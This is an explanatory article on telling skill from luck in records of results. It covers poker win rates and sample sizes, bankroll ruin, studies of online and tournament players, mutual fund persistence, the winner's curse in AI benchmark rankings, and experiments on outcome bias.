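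Individual results vary a lot around these averages. The chance that the total will return to zero at some point after *n* blocks is twice the chance that it is below zero after *n* blocks. So after 10,000 hands, the player still has a 53% chance of returning to zero at some later time, and after 100,000 hands the chance is about 5%.

Bailey and López de Prado, in *Stop-outs under serial correlation and the triple penance rule*, ask a related question about investment managers, whose employers have to decide how large a loss to tolerate. They find that, for a chosen level of bad luck, recovering from the deepest loss takes three times as long as reaching it. For the poker player, the total that 97.5% of such players would exceed at each moment falls to about −1,230 big blinds after 24,600 hands and returns to zero only after about 98,000 hands in total.

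### How many hands it takes to be confident

Dividing the total by *n* gives the average result per block, which has a standard deviation of *σ*/√*n*. This standard deviation is called the *standard error*, and it is the usual gap between a player's record and their true win rate. After 10,000 hands the standard error is 8 bb/100, so a player who truly wins 5 bb/100 will have a result between −3 and +13 only about two-thirds of the time.

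Statisticians often regard a result as distinguishable from zero if it is at least 1.96 standard errors away, because a player who exactly breaks even would land that far out, in either direction, only 5% of the time. The expected result reaches this distance when *μ* = 1.96*σ*/√*n*, or

*n* = (1.96*σ*/*μ*)².

With a win rate of 5 and a standard deviation of 80, this gives 983 blocks, or about 98,000 hands. That is nearly four years of play for Galfond's casino player. Because the formula squares *μ*, a player with half the win rate needs four times as many hands, about 393,000. A player who wins 1 bb/100 needs about 2.5 million.

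Even these samples are enough only half the time, since half of all players with a given win rate will do worse than expected. The player with the 5 bb/100 edge needs about 200,000 hands for an 80% chance of a result at least 1.96 standard errors above zero. Statistical methods that remove some of the luck can considerably reduce the number of hands needed.

The rake makes the problem much worse because it removes a large part of the edge but leaves the luck about the same. *Playing the Player* (Paterson and Sanders, 2025) reports the results of Patrick, a program that played 64,267 hands against 7,159 people for real money at very low stakes. Patrick won 13.8 bb/100 before the rake and 3.0 after it. With a standard deviation of 80 bb/100, it would take about 13,000 hands to distinguish a true win rate of 13.8 from zero, but about 273,000 to distinguish one of 3.0.

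Paterson and Sanders's estimate that Patrick's result is accurate to about ±2 bb/100 seems too optimistic. With a standard deviation of 80, the standard error over 64,267 hands is 3.2, which makes the usual 95% margin about ±6. Their data support the wider margin. Patrick's results over stretches of 10,000 hands varied by up to 18 bb/100, close to the gap of about 20 expected between the best and worst of six such stretches. The record is good evidence that Patrick played better than its average opponent, who lost 13.0 bb/100, but weak evidence that it could beat the rake, because a break-even player would do at least as well about 17% of the time.

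Researchers had the same difficulty in a match between the program Claudico and four professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em, in which players may bet any amount up to all they have. According to *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), Claudico lost by more than 9 bb per 100 hands over 80,000 hands, but the result fell just short of statistical significance. If the hands were independent, this implies a standard deviation of about 130 bb per 100 hands. For the later match between the program Libratus and four top professionals, the organisers raised the number of hands to 120,000 and got a conclusive result.

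### A flaw too small to notice in a lifetime

Cepheus, the two-player hold'em program, is an extreme case of an edge that nobody could detect from results. It learned by playing against itself. At each decision, it tracked regret, which is how much better each alternative would have done than the play it chose, and then chose the alternatives with the most regret more often. According to the University of Alberta's *poker playing program knows when to fold em* (2015), the program ran on more than 4,000 processors for two months and played the equivalent of over a billion billion hands.

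This process brings the strategy closer to equilibrium but never quite reaches it, so the researchers had to decide when to stop. In *Heads-up Limit Hold’em Poker is Solved*, Bowling, Burch and colleagues call a game "essentially solved" if a lifetime of play could not show, with 95% confidence, that the strategy falls short of a perfect one. They imagine someone who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years, which is about 61 million hands. This player always makes the best possible response to Cepheus.

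The standard deviation of one hand in this game is about 5 big blinds, so the standard error over the 61 million hands is 5/√61,320,000, or about 0.00064 big blinds per hand. Multiplying by 1.64, the usual figure for a one-sided 95% test, gives a threshold of 0.00105. A perfect opponent can win 0.000986 big blinds per hand from Cepheus, just under the threshold.

Over a lifetime, the perfect opponent would win about 60,000 big blinds on average, with a standard deviation of about 39,000, so it would have about a 6% chance of finishing behind. The expected profit would reach 1.96 standard errors only after about 99 million hands, or 113 years at the same pace. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture gives a figure of about 25 million hands, at which point the expected profit equals only one standard error.

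Researchers know about this flaw because they calculated the best response to the strategy, without playing any hands against it. The same calculation showed that, at equilibrium, the dealer wins about 8.9 bb/100 from the other player. An edge of this size would show up in about 12,000 hands.

The project also shows how hard it is to find the best players in a large group. In an extended version of the paper, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) report that visitors to a website played about 3.56 million hands against Cepheus, which won 17.0 ± 0.5 bb/100. The visitors with the best scores were more likely to be the luckiest than the strongest. Over 500 hands, for example, the standard error is about 22 bb/100, which is larger than most differences in skill between them.

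To reduce this problem, the researchers took the 821 usernames with at least 500 hands and split each one's hands into two sets. They ranked the players on the first set and measured their play on the second, so luck in the ranking could not affect the measurement. In the second set, the top fifth lost 8.7 bb/100 and the bottom fifth lost 22.5. The ranking therefore reflected some real skill, though even the top fifth lost heavily.

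### Judging a player by a losing run

The formula gives the likely results for a known win rate. Players usually know their results instead, and want to know whether they are good enough to win. How likely that is depends partly on how common winning players are.

Suppose 30% of players truly win 5 bb/100 and the other 70% lose 5 bb/100, all with a standard deviation of 80 bb/100. A player has lost 3 bb/100 over 10,000 hands, a sample size that gives a standard error of 8 bb/100. This result is one standard error below a winner's expected result and a quarter of a standard error above a loser's. The height of a normal curve at a distance of *z* standard errors from its centre is proportional to e^(−*z*²/2), which gives 0.607 for the winner and 0.969 for the loser. The result is therefore about 0.63 times as likely for a winner as for a loser.

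In a group of 1,000 players, 300 are winners and 700 are losers. Multiplying the 300 by 0.626 gives 188, so winners make up 188/(188 + 700), or about 21%, of the players with this result. The losing run lowers the chance that the player is a winner only from 30% to about 21%.

If the player has lost at the same rate over 100,000 hands, the standard error is only 2.5. The result is 3.2 standard errors below a winner's expectation and 0.8 above a loser's, so a winner is less than a hundredth as likely as a loser to get it. The chance that the player is a winner falls to about 0.4%.

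This method is *Bayes' theorem*. The chance before seeing the results is called the *prior*, and in this example it is 30%. Other priors give the following chances.

| Prior chance of being a winner | After losing 3 bb/100 over 10,000 hands | After losing 3 bb/100 over 100,000 hands |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.5% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 21% | 0.4% |
| 60% | 48% | 1.4% |
| 80% | 71% | 3.6% |

A player who had good reasons to be 80% confident that their strategy wins should still be fairly confident after losing money over 10,000 hands, and would be wrong to give up a sound strategy because of that loss. If the losses continue for 100,000 hands, bad luck is no longer a plausible explanation, even for that player. A player who started at 30% was more likely to be a losing player than a winning one before the first hand. That player may well be right to quit after losing over 10,000 hands, but mainly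 because of the low prior rather than the losses.

In this example, only the total won or lost affects the odds that a player is a winner. Losing 300 big blinds changes them by the same amount whether it takes 1,000 hands or 10,000, and breaking even over any number of hands leaves the chance at 30%. Starting from 30%, a player must be about 540 big blinds ahead to have an even chance of being a winner, and about 2,430 ahead to have a 95% chance. Real players have many different win rates, so the length of a record matters too. Someone who is exactly even after a million hands probably has a true win rate close to zero.

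Choosing the prior is the hardest part. Kimberg (2002), in *Good News for Smart Players*, argues that someone who has won all of three or four sessions is probably still a losing player, because winners are rare and losers often have good nights. The formula supports this. In sessions of 300 hands, a player who wins 5 bb/100 finishes ahead about 54% of the time, and one who loses 5 bb/100 about 46%. Four winning sessions therefore roughly double the odds that a player is a winner. If only 10% of players are winners, the chance that this player is one rises from 10% to about 18%.

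Kimberg recommends using the most specific group for which the share of winners is known, such as experienced players who study the game. But people choose flattering groups for themselves. Kimberg guesses that if only 10% of players were winners, players asked about people just like themselves would estimate that about 60% of them were winners. According to the table, this mistake matters a lot after 10,000 hands and very little after 100,000.

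The same reasoning applies to estimating the size of a win rate. In Card Player's *Estimating Your Winrate*, the poker writer Ed Miller considers a player who has won $2,600 in 200 hours in a game with a $5 big blind. Miller starts from the average player, who loses about $12 an hour if the house takes $120 an hour from a table of ten, and then adjusts that figure using the player's results. Most people would start instead from the player's own average of $13 an hour.

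Miller leaves out the calculation, but it is short if true win rates also follow a bell curve. Suppose their standard deviation is $20 an hour, and the player sees 30 hands an hour with the usual standard deviation of 80 big blinds per 100 hands. The standard error of the player's win rate over 200 hours is then about $15.50 an hour. Combining the average player's win rate with this player's recorded rate, each weighted by its precision, gives an estimate of about $3.60 an hour. The chance that the player's true win rate is positive is only about 62%.

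### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that total winnings follow a bell curve, so it can be badly wrong for tournaments, where a few rare prizes account for most of the winnings. Suppose 1,000 players each pay $100 to enter and the winner takes the whole $100,000. A player who is 50% likelier to win than average has a 0.15% chance of winning and makes an average profit of $50 per entry. After 100 tournaments, the formula gives a 45% chance of being behind. The actual chance is 86%, because the player is behind unless they have won at least once.

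Real tournaments often pay about a tenth of the field, so losing runs are usually less extreme than this, but they can still be very long. *Tournaments*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, gives the example of the World Series of Poker main event, which has more than 6,000 entrants who pay $10,000 each. A good player might make an average profit of $5,000 per entry, but should have over $1 million set aside to play such events regularly. Since the main event is held once a year, nobody can play it often enough to learn much from the results.

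The formula also assumes that the win rate stays the same. Suppose a player wins 8 bb/100 over 50,000 hands, then the weak opponents leave and the player loses 2 bb/100 over the next 50,000. The player has won 3 bb/100 overall but should now expect to lose. A longer record reduces the effect of luck, but more of its hands were played under conditions that no longer hold.

A good record against one opponent may not predict results against another. In the 2017 tests by Bowling and colleagues, a program from 2009 lost 1.9 bb/100 to Cepheus, slightly less than the 2.3 bb/100 its 2008 predecessor lost. But the newer program was much weaker against a perfect opponent, which could win 44 bb/100 from it, compared with 27 from the older one.

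Results may also depend on each other. According to the MIT slides, players often lose the most just after losing more than they had planned to, and many stop early when ahead and keep playing when behind. If losing makes a player play worse, losing runs are longer and deeper than those calculated with the formula. In finance, Bailey and López de Prado estimate that because firms wrongly assume that returns are independent and normally distributed, they dismiss up to three times as many skilled managers as they intend to.

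Finally, the formula assumes that the player can always afford the next hand. A *bankroll* is the money a player has set aside for poker. If a player with a bankroll of *B* big blinds never changes stakes or adds money, the chance of eventually losing it all is about

e^(−2*μB*/*σ*²),

which follows from a theorem by Yuri Prohorov that Schulte-Geers and Stadje restate. With a win rate of 5 and a standard deviation of 80, a player with 1,000 big blinds has a 21% chance of going broke. This is much higher than the 2.4% chance of being behind after 100,000 hands, because a player who goes broke can't keep playing until the luck turns. With 2,000 big blinds the chance is 4.4%, and with 4,000 it is 0.2%. Doubling the bankroll squares the probability, and so does doubling the win rate.

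The MIT slides recommend a bankroll of 20 times the maximum buy-in for no-limit cash games and give the chance of going broke as 2%. If the maximum is 100 big blinds, that figure is about right for a player who wins 5 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100) with a standard deviation of 70 bb/100. For a player who wins only 2.5 bb/100 with a standard deviation of 80, the chance is 21%. A losing player will eventually go broke with any bankroll.

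In the accompanying MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, the speaker advises players to move to lower stakes as their bankroll shrinks. A player who halves the stakes after losing half the money still has the same number of big blinds, so a winning player can survive a much longer run of bad luck. The speaker adds that players who are losing are often not good enough for their stakes. Moving down also helps them, because opponents at lower stakes may be weak enough to beat, and if they aren't, the players lose less money finding that out.

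## What large records of real play show

The calculations so far assumed a win rate. Online poker sites deal millions of hands a month, so researchers can also check how well players' past results predict their later ones. If poker were pure luck, the two would be unrelated.

Potter van Loon, van den Assem and van Dolder (2015), in *Beyond Chance?*, analysed a year of no-limit hold'em played for real money at a major online site, from October 2009 to September 2010. They bought the data from a company that collects and sells records of hands, mostly to players who want to study their opponents. The data cover 76.9 million hands at big blinds of $0.25, $2 and $10. Hands had about six players on average, which gives 456 million individual results.

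Only 32% of the roughly 611,000 players finished in profit. Without the rake, 37.5% would have, still a minority because a small number of players won large amounts from everyone else. The 32% doesn't measure how many had a winning strategy, because half of the players played 71 hands or fewer. With a standard deviation of 80 bb/100, the standard error over 71 hands is about 95 bb/100, so luck decided most of these results.

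### The best players, six months later

To look for skill, Potter van Loon and colleagues ranked the 36,570 players with at least 1,000 hands between October and March by win rate and divided them into ten equal groups, or deciles. They then checked the results of the 20,632 who played again between April and September. All the win rates in the table are in bb/100, before the rake.

| Rank in October–March | October–March, plain average | October–March, weighted by hands | April–September, plain average | April–September, weighted by hands |
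|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top tenth | 34.7 | 32.7 | −23.0 | 5.1 |
| Second tenth | 17.5 | 17.2 | −13.1 | 6.1 |
| Fifth tenth | 4.1 | 4.1 | −13.7 | 4.5 |
| Ninth tenth | −14.9 | −14.7 | −25.7 | 0.0 |
| Bottom tenth | −37.7 | −36.1 | −42.5 | −5.9 |

In the later months, the top tenth lost 23.0 bb/100 by the plain average but won 5.1 by the weighted average. The plain average counts every player equally, however few hands they played, while the weighted average is the group's total winnings divided by its total hands.

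Suppose two equally good players play a game with no rake. One loses 100 big blinds in 50 hands and quits, for a win rate of −200 bb/100. The other wins those 100 big blinds, then breaks even until hand 1,000, for a win rate of +10. The unweighted average of their win rates is −95 bb/100, although together they broke even. Players who run out of money early keep their very low win rates, while players who start well keep playing, and their high win rates shrink over more hands. In the real data, the 19% of players with fewer than 100 hands in the later months averaged −79.9 bb/100, and the rest averaged −4.6.

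The weighted average is therefore the better measure of how well the group played, and by that measure the top tenth fell from 32.7 to 5.1 bb/100. This is *regression to the mean*. Extreme results usually come partly from skill and partly from luck, and only the skill carries over, so the same players' next results are less extreme on average. The gap between the top and bottom tenths shrank from 68.8 bb/100 to 11.0, about 16% of its original size. Potter van Loon and colleagues got a similar figure from all the players together. For every extra 1 bb/100 that players had won in the earlier months, they won an average of about 0.17 more in the later ones.

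Luck on this scale is about what we would expect from the standard error. Half of the ranked players had fewer than 2,245 hands, and for a sample of that size the standard error is about 17 bb/100. If 36,570 equally skilled players each played 2,245 hands, the luckiest tenth would still finish about 30 bb/100 above the average.

The remaining gap of 11.0 bb/100 is more than twelve times its own standard error, so luck can't explain it. Skill differences also seem to last. The differences between players stayed nearly constant when the researchers compared equal numbers of hands from each player and corrected for luck in the measurements.

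Even the top tenth of players may not have won enough to cover the rake. Across all hands, players paid about 6.6 bb/100 in rake. At that rate, a group that wins 5.1 bb/100 before the rake loses 1.5 after it. However, good players probably pay less because they enter fewer pots, and many received rebates. When each player counts equally, the average rake rises to 16 bb/100, because players with few hands tended to pay more per hand.

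The top tenth also did slightly worse in the later months than the second tenth. Ranking by win rate favours players with few hands, whose results vary most. Of the top tenth who returned, 12.3% fell to the bottom tenth, more than the 10% expected by chance. Dividing each win rate by its standard error before ranking reduces this problem. With that ranking, only 5.4% fell to the bottom tenth and 20.7% stayed in the top tenth. The top tenth also won 6.2 bb/100 in the later months, more than any other group.

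Individual results remained very hard to predict. A player's earlier win rate explained only 2.2% of the variation in later win rates. But when the researchers combined the players into 100 groups by rank, the earlier results explained 66.7% of the variation between groups. Each group had played about 2.1 million hands in the earlier months, so most of the luck averaged out.

### Skill "dominates" after 1,500 hands

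In many places, poker's legality depends on whether it is mainly a game of skill or chance. Potter van Loon and colleagues concluded that skill dominates after about 1,500 hands, which takes 19 to 25 hours at one online table. This threshold measures something different from the estimate that a player who wins 5 bb/100 needs about 98,000 hands to show it, so the two figures don't conflict.

The researchers compared a better player with a worse one over the same number of hands. Suppose skill decides who wins more with probability *s*, and otherwise luck decides and each has an even chance. The better player then finishes ahead with probability

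*s* + (1 − *s*)/2.

The better player finishes ahead more than 75% of the time when *s* is above one half, so they said that skill dominates above that 75% threshold.

One study ranked players by their win rate from October to March divided by its standard error, and took the best 1% and the worst 1%. It then drew hands at random from each group's play between April and September and compared the totals, repeating this 25,000 times for each number of hands. The best group's total was lower than the worst group's in 47% of the draws of 10 hands, 29% of the draws of 1,000 and 4% of the draws of 10,000. It was higher in 75% of the draws of 1,471 hands.

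Using separate months for the ranking and the test was important because a player who gets good cards will bet more aggressively and also win more. Measuring playing style and winnings over the same hands therefore makes aggression look more skilful than it is. An expert witness in a 2012 federal case in New York, who found that skill shows after only a few hundred hands, had measured them this way.

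The best and worst 1% differed by 21.2 bb/100, more than four times the 5 bb/100 edge. The standard of proof was also much lower. The table compares the questions, using a standard deviation of 80 bb/100 in the last two rows.

| Question | Difference in win rate | Hands needed |
|---|---|---|
| When does a player from the best 1% beat one from the worst 1% three times in four? | 21.2 bb/100 | 1,471 |
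| When does a player from the best tenth beat one from the worst tenth three times in four? | About 10 bb/100 | 6,512 |
| When is a player who wins 5 bb/100 in profit three times in four? | 5 bb/100 | About 11,600 |
| When is that player's expected result 1.96 standard errors above zero? | 5 bb/100 | About 98,000 |

After 1,500 hands, a player who wins 5 bb/100 on average still has a 40% chance of being behind. The 1,500-hand figure may help a court decide whether skill matters in poker, but it is little help to players trying to tell whether their own strategy wins.

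### Tournament players and golfers

Another way to test for skill is to identify the good players before the games start. Levitt and Miles (2011), in *The Role of Skill Versus Luck in Poker*, did this for the 57 tournaments of the 2010 World Series of Poker. They classed 720 of the 32,496 entrants as highly skilled because those players had won a World Series event before, had been among the top money winners in 2009 or appeared in published rankings. The skilled players earned a return of 30.5% on their entry fees, while everyone else lost 15.6%. All the entrants together lost 7.5%, the share the organisers kept.

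The skilled group's return of 30.5% is less precise than it looks. About 73% of the group's profit came from one tournament, the main event. Without it, the skilled players made 9.8% and the other players lost 13.8%. Levitt and Miles call the difference between the groups highly significant. But prizes varied so much between players that, by a rough calculation, the standard error of the skilled group's return is about 22 percentage points. With the main event included, the gap of 46 points between the groups is therefore only about twice its own standard error.

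The skilled players also won prizes 12% more often than the average entrant, which is stronger evidence. Since roughly a tenth of entrants get a prize, that is about 100 extra prizes in 8,850 entries, while luck would typically add or remove about 30. However, the 311 past winners of World Series events lost 14.3%, nearly as much as the unskilled group. Having won one tournament, sometimes many years ago, was apparently a poor sign of skill.

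Levitt and Miles also compared pairs of one skilled and one unskilled player in the same tournament, where at least one of the two had won a prize. The skilled player finished higher 54.9% of the time. In baseball, which is widely regarded as a game of skill, teams that had reached the playoffs the year before won 55.7% of their games against teams that hadn't.

In *Poker Superstars*, Croson, Fishman and Pope (2008) made a similar comparison with golf. They had no full entry lists for the poker tournaments, so they looked only at players who reached the last 18. There were 899 of them in 81 poker tournaments and 218 in 48 professional golf tournaments. Poker players who had reached the last 18 before finished an average of 0.78 places higher than those who hadn't. In golf, the difference was 1.42 places, but the estimates were too uncertain to show a real difference between the two games.

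Croson and colleagues conclude that top poker players differ in skill about as much as top golfers do, but the evidence for this is weak. Past results explained less than 3% of the variation in finishing places in either game, so the two games are similar mainly in being hard to predict once the field is down to 18. The golfers also reached the last 18 much more regularly. About 42% of them did so at least four times in a single year, compared with 8% of the poker players over about five years, although the number of tournaments each poker player entered is unknown.

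Levitt and Miles point out another problem. Players who take more risks early on go out early more often, but have more chips when they survive. Among the last 18 they look better than cautious players, even if the two styles earn the same overall.

### Luck and skill among mutual funds

Investors who choose a mutual fund by its past returns face the same problem. In *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, Fama and French (2010) studied 3,156 actively managed funds that invested mainly in American shares between 1984 and 2006. They measured each fund's *alpha*, which is its average return minus that of a passive portfolio with similar exposure to the market and to types of shares, such as those of small companies. After costs, the funds as a whole earned about 1% a year less than the passive portfolios.

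About 30% of the funds had a positive alpha after costs. To see how many would have one by luck alone, Fama and French subtracted each fund's alpha from its monthly returns. This gave them imaginary funds whose managers had exactly enough skill to cover their costs. They then drew months at random to create 10,000 alternative histories.

Real funds that ranked above 90% of the others beat their passive portfolios by more than 3.3% a year. But in about 90% of the simulated histories, funds at the same rank did even better, after adjusting for how precisely each alpha could be measured. Fama and French concluded that most of the funds with positive alphas were just lucky. A few managers probably had enough skill to more than cover their costs, but investors couldn't distinguish them from lucky managers with less skill.

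Fama and French estimated that true alphas before costs have a standard deviation of about 1.25% a year. The average standard error of a fund's measured alpha was 3.4%. If true alphas follow a bell curve around zero, about 12% of a typical fund's measured alpha is likely to be real (1.25²/(1.25² + 3.4²)). A fund that beat its passive portfolio by 3.4% a year before costs would therefore have an expected true advantage of about 0.4% a year, which is less than most funds charge.

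Other researchers have found more skill. Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2010), in *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, estimated that the managers of 75% of funds just covered their costs, and that a significant share did better before 1996 but almost none by 2006. Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, found a flaw in Fama and French's simulations. The simulations sometimes used even fewer months of data for funds that already had short histories, which produced extreme results by chance and made real funds look worse in comparison. The test could therefore miss funds that truly earned more than 10% a year above their benchmark. An earlier study had the opposite flaw and found skill where there was none. After correcting both flaws, Harvey and Liu concluded that the evidence falls somewhere between the two studies' results. Fama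 and French were probably too pessimistic about how many skilled managers exist, but identifying them by their returns is still difficult.

More recent records are mixed. *U.S. Persistence Scorecard*, by Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues, reports that of the 505 American share funds in the top quarter in 2021, none stayed there in every year through 2025. Only about two would have done so by chance alone. Of the funds in the top quarter in 2023, 33% stayed there for the next two years, compared with the 6% expected by chance.

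This could be skill, but funds that hold similar shares also tend to do well or badly together for years. Over longer periods, some rankings have reversed. Of the funds in the top quarter for the five years to 2020, 12% were in the top quarter for the next five years and 31% were in the bottom quarter. If the rankings were pure luck, the two percentages would be about equal, so the reversal probably reflects changes in which kinds of shares did well.

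### The winner's curse

The top result in a ranking usually overstates how good the winner is, because a competitor is more likely to come first after good luck than after bad. This is called the *winner's curse*, a term from auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. The effect grows with the number of competitors. If 1,000 break-even poker players each play 10,000 hands, the top finisher should have a win rate of about 26 bb/100.

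Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured this effect in public rankings of language models. One ranking, SWE-bench Verified, scores models by the share of 500 programming tasks they complete. In February 2026 it listed 173 entries, with two tied for first at 79.2%. That score has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points if the tasks are a random sample of the programming work the test is meant to represent.

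The researchers repeatedly drew random subsets of the 500 tasks, ranked the models on each subset and measured how far the winner's score exceeded its score on all 500. After adjusting for the subsets' smaller size, they estimated that the leaders' scores were 0.9 points too high. Thirteen models, including the two leaders, scored too close together to tell apart. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points.

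To test the correction, Xu and colleagues split the tasks of 14 benchmarks in half, ranked the models on one half and scored them again on the other. The winners' scores were off by an average of 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after it. The overstatement was largest on short tests, reaching 3.86 points on one with 50 tasks. Halving the overstatement takes about four times as many tasks. Keeping the tasks secret doesn't reduce it, because the winner's curse occurs even when no one has seen the questions.

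The simplest protection is to judge the winner on new results, as the poker researchers did. When no new results are available, a statistical correction can help. *Inference on effect size after multiple hypothesis testing* (2025) develops such corrections and applies them to the five best of 371 bond funds.

### Missing players and hidden decisions

Records of results leave out people who stopped early. In the five years after Ganti and colleagues ranked the funds, companies closed or merged 23% of those in the bottom quarter but only 10% of those in the top quarter. A list of funds still open therefore makes fund managers look better than they were. Morningstar's *US Active Passive Barometer* (2026) avoids this by counting closed funds as failures. It finds that 21% of active funds survived and beat their passive counterparts over the ten years through 2025.

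Quitting can also make luck look like skill. A poker player who loses for six months may have little money left for the next six, so a short losing run can end their play and leave them with another bad win rate, even if they are as good as anyone else. In the online records, players from the bottom tenth returned about as often as players from the top tenth (59% and 57%), but they may have had less money to play with.

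To rule this out, Potter van Loon and colleagues compared each player's first 1,000 hands with their next 1,000, then repeated the comparison with sets of 5,000 and 10,000 hands. Better early results still predicted better later ones. But the check left out everyone who quit before the end of the second set, so it provides little evidence about players who lose quickly and leave.

It is also unclear why experienced players do better. Most groups of players who had played at least 1,000 hands in the earlier months made a profit before the rake in the later months, although the average over all hands in the data is zero. These players may have improved with practice, or weaker players may have given up sooner.

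Even a long record of winnings doesn't show which decisions earned the money. Croson and colleagues could not tell whether successful players were better at calculating odds, reading opponents or bluffing. The online data show that players who put money into the pot with fewer of their hands before the shared cards were dealt, and those who bet and raised more often instead of calling, won somewhat more on average. But a particular player wouldn't necessarily win more by copying them. Someone who wins 5 bb/100 may be choosing starting hands very well and bluffing far too often, and they couldn't tell from their win rate alone that they should bluff less.

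## Experiments on judging other people's decisions

A win rate can't show which of a player's decisions were good, so the decisions themselves have to be examined. Psychologists have tested whether people can do this fairly when they already know the outcome. In these experiments, people read about a choice, what the decision maker knew and what happened next, and then rate the decision. Some versions end well and others badly, but the choice and the information behind it stay the same. A difference in ratings between the versions is a sign of outcome bias.

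### The same operation with two endings

Baron and Hershey reported five experiments of this kind in their 1988 article. In the first, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical decisions. One concerned a 55-year-old man whose heart condition caused chest pain and had forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeded, and in another the man died.

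On the numbers given, the operation looks like a good choice. If the figure of 70 applies to patients who survive, the man can expect 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 more years with the operation and 10 without it. Baron and Hershey asked the students to rate the quality of the thinking behind the physician's decision, from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite choice would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died.

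In seven pairs of cases that differed only in how they ended, students rated the decisions that ended well an average of 0.70 points higher. They rated the successful version higher in 44% of comparisons, the failed version higher in 9%, and the two equally in the rest. Because each student saw both versions, many remembered their first answer and repeated it, which probably made the gap smaller.

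Twenty students are too few to measure the effect precisely. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of the heart case with 692 people recruited online. Each person read only one version, in which either the physician or the patient made the decision and the operation either succeeded or failed. Before rating the decision, everyone had to correctly identify the operation's death rate, which was 8%.

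| Who decided | Average rating after success | Average rating after failure | Difference | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.77 |

The last column gives *Cohen's d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the individual ratings. For the physician, the difference was 1.36 and the standard deviation for the two groups combined was about 1.25, so *d* is about 1.1. Psychologists use *d* to compare experiments that have different scales. If the ratings follow bell curves, a *d* of 1.10 means that a random person who read about a success would rate the decision higher than a random person who read about a failure about 78% of the time. This would happen 71% of the time with a *d* of 0.77, and 50% of the time with no effect.

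These are large effects, but the average ratings stayed above zero even after a failure, so on the whole people still thought the operation had been the right choice. The experiment had no version that left out the result, so it can't show whether success raised the ratings, failure lowered them, or both. The questions that checked people's understanding also asked whether the operation had succeeded, which may have drawn extra attention to the result.

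Some of the extra penalty for physicians may have come from ethical concerns. When people explained their ratings of the physician, 29 of the 175 who had read about a failure raised such concerns, compared with 16 of the 177 who had read about a success. Many of those who raised them thought the patient should have made the decision.

### Gambles and decks of cards

In medical cases, readers may suspect that the physician knew more than they do. Baron and Hershey's third experiment avoided this problem by using gambles. The 40 students were told to assume that a fair roulette wheel settled every gamble and that the person choosing knew no more than they did.

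In one case, a man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. The gamble has an expected value of $240, so it is a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't mind the risk. On a scale from −30 to 30, the students rated his decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

The man learned the wheel's result even if he took the $200. The students rated that cautious choice at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and at 9.3 if it would have won. Over all the gambles, ratings averaged 9.9 points higher when the person gambled and won than when the person gambled and lost. When the person had turned the gamble down, ratings were 5.0 points higher if it would have lost. Similarly, observers may think less of a poker player's fold after seeing the card that would have won the pot.

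In the fifth experiment, judges who relied on the results would prefer the worse decision maker. The 111 participants were taking Baron's class on thinking and decision making. They imagined that another student would twice choose a deck of cards and draw a card from it. The participant and the student would both win $20 each time the card was red. One deck was ordinary, half red and half black. The other, a mystery deck, had an unknown number of red cards.

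In one version, the other student chose the mystery deck, won with a red card, then switched to the ordinary deck and won again. Switching was a mistake because, if every possible share of red cards was equally likely at first, drawing one red card raises the expected share in the mystery deck from a half to two-thirds. In another version, the student first drew a black card from the mystery deck, which lowers the expected share to a third. The student was right to switch to the ordinary deck but lost again.

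Before and after reading about these choices, the participants said whether they would let the other student choose for them, at prices from receiving $5 to paying $5. After the mistaken switch that won, 13 became more willing and 1 less willing. After the correct switch that lost, 3 became more willing and 12 less willing. The other 29 people, half of the two groups, didn't change their answers.

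Experience doesn't seem to remove the effect either. *Even seasoned pilots fall prey to outcome bias* (Dolan, 2024) describes it among pilots who judged decisions in simulated flights.

### Whether people think outcomes should count

These ratings would not be mistaken if people took "a good decision" to mean one that worked out well. Baron and Hershey therefore asked the last eight students in the first experiment whether outcomes should count. Seven said no and one was unsure, but the seven still rated successful decisions higher. Four of the eight said they had not taken the outcome into account, but all four had favoured the successes, by 0.29 to 1.43 points.

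The fourth experiment had 29 students. Baron and Hershey used a student's ratings of the decisions only if the student said afterwards that outcomes should not count. They also specified that the physician who made the decision never performed the operation, so students couldn't blame a death on that physician's surgery. The students still rated decisions that ended well 2.9 points higher than those that ended badly, on the scale from −30 to 30. They also predicted that the physicians who made the successful decisions would be more competent in future, by 3.4 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

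This 2.9-point gap is about 5% of the scale, compared with 12% in the first experiment and 17% in the gambles. The stricter conditions may have reduced the effect, but the groups were too small to tell.

In the replication by Aiyer and colleagues, 44 people said that outcomes should probably or definitely not count. On average, they rated the decision 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure, which gives a *d* of 0.64. With so few people, the true figure could plausibly lie between 0.21 and 1.08.

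Most of the others thought outcomes should count. The average answer in each group was between 4.1 and 4.5 on a scale where 5 meant "definitely yes". So, unlike Baron and Hershey's students, most people in the replication were not breaking a rule they accepted. Whether they were making a mistake depends on whether outcomes should count.

They may also have given these answers to justify the ratings they had just made. People who had read about a success thought that outcomes should count slightly more (4.44) than people who had read about a failure did (4.20). Yet only about 16% of participants mentioned the outcome when they explained their ratings.

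### Outcome bias and hindsight bias

*Hindsight bias* is the tendency to judge an outcome, once it is known, as more predictable than it was. It differs from outcome bias, though the same person can show both. Suppose a patient dies in an operation with an 8% death rate. Someone who now believes the risk must have looked more like 20% at the time shows hindsight bias. It is outcome bias to accept the 8% figure but think less of the decision because the patient died.

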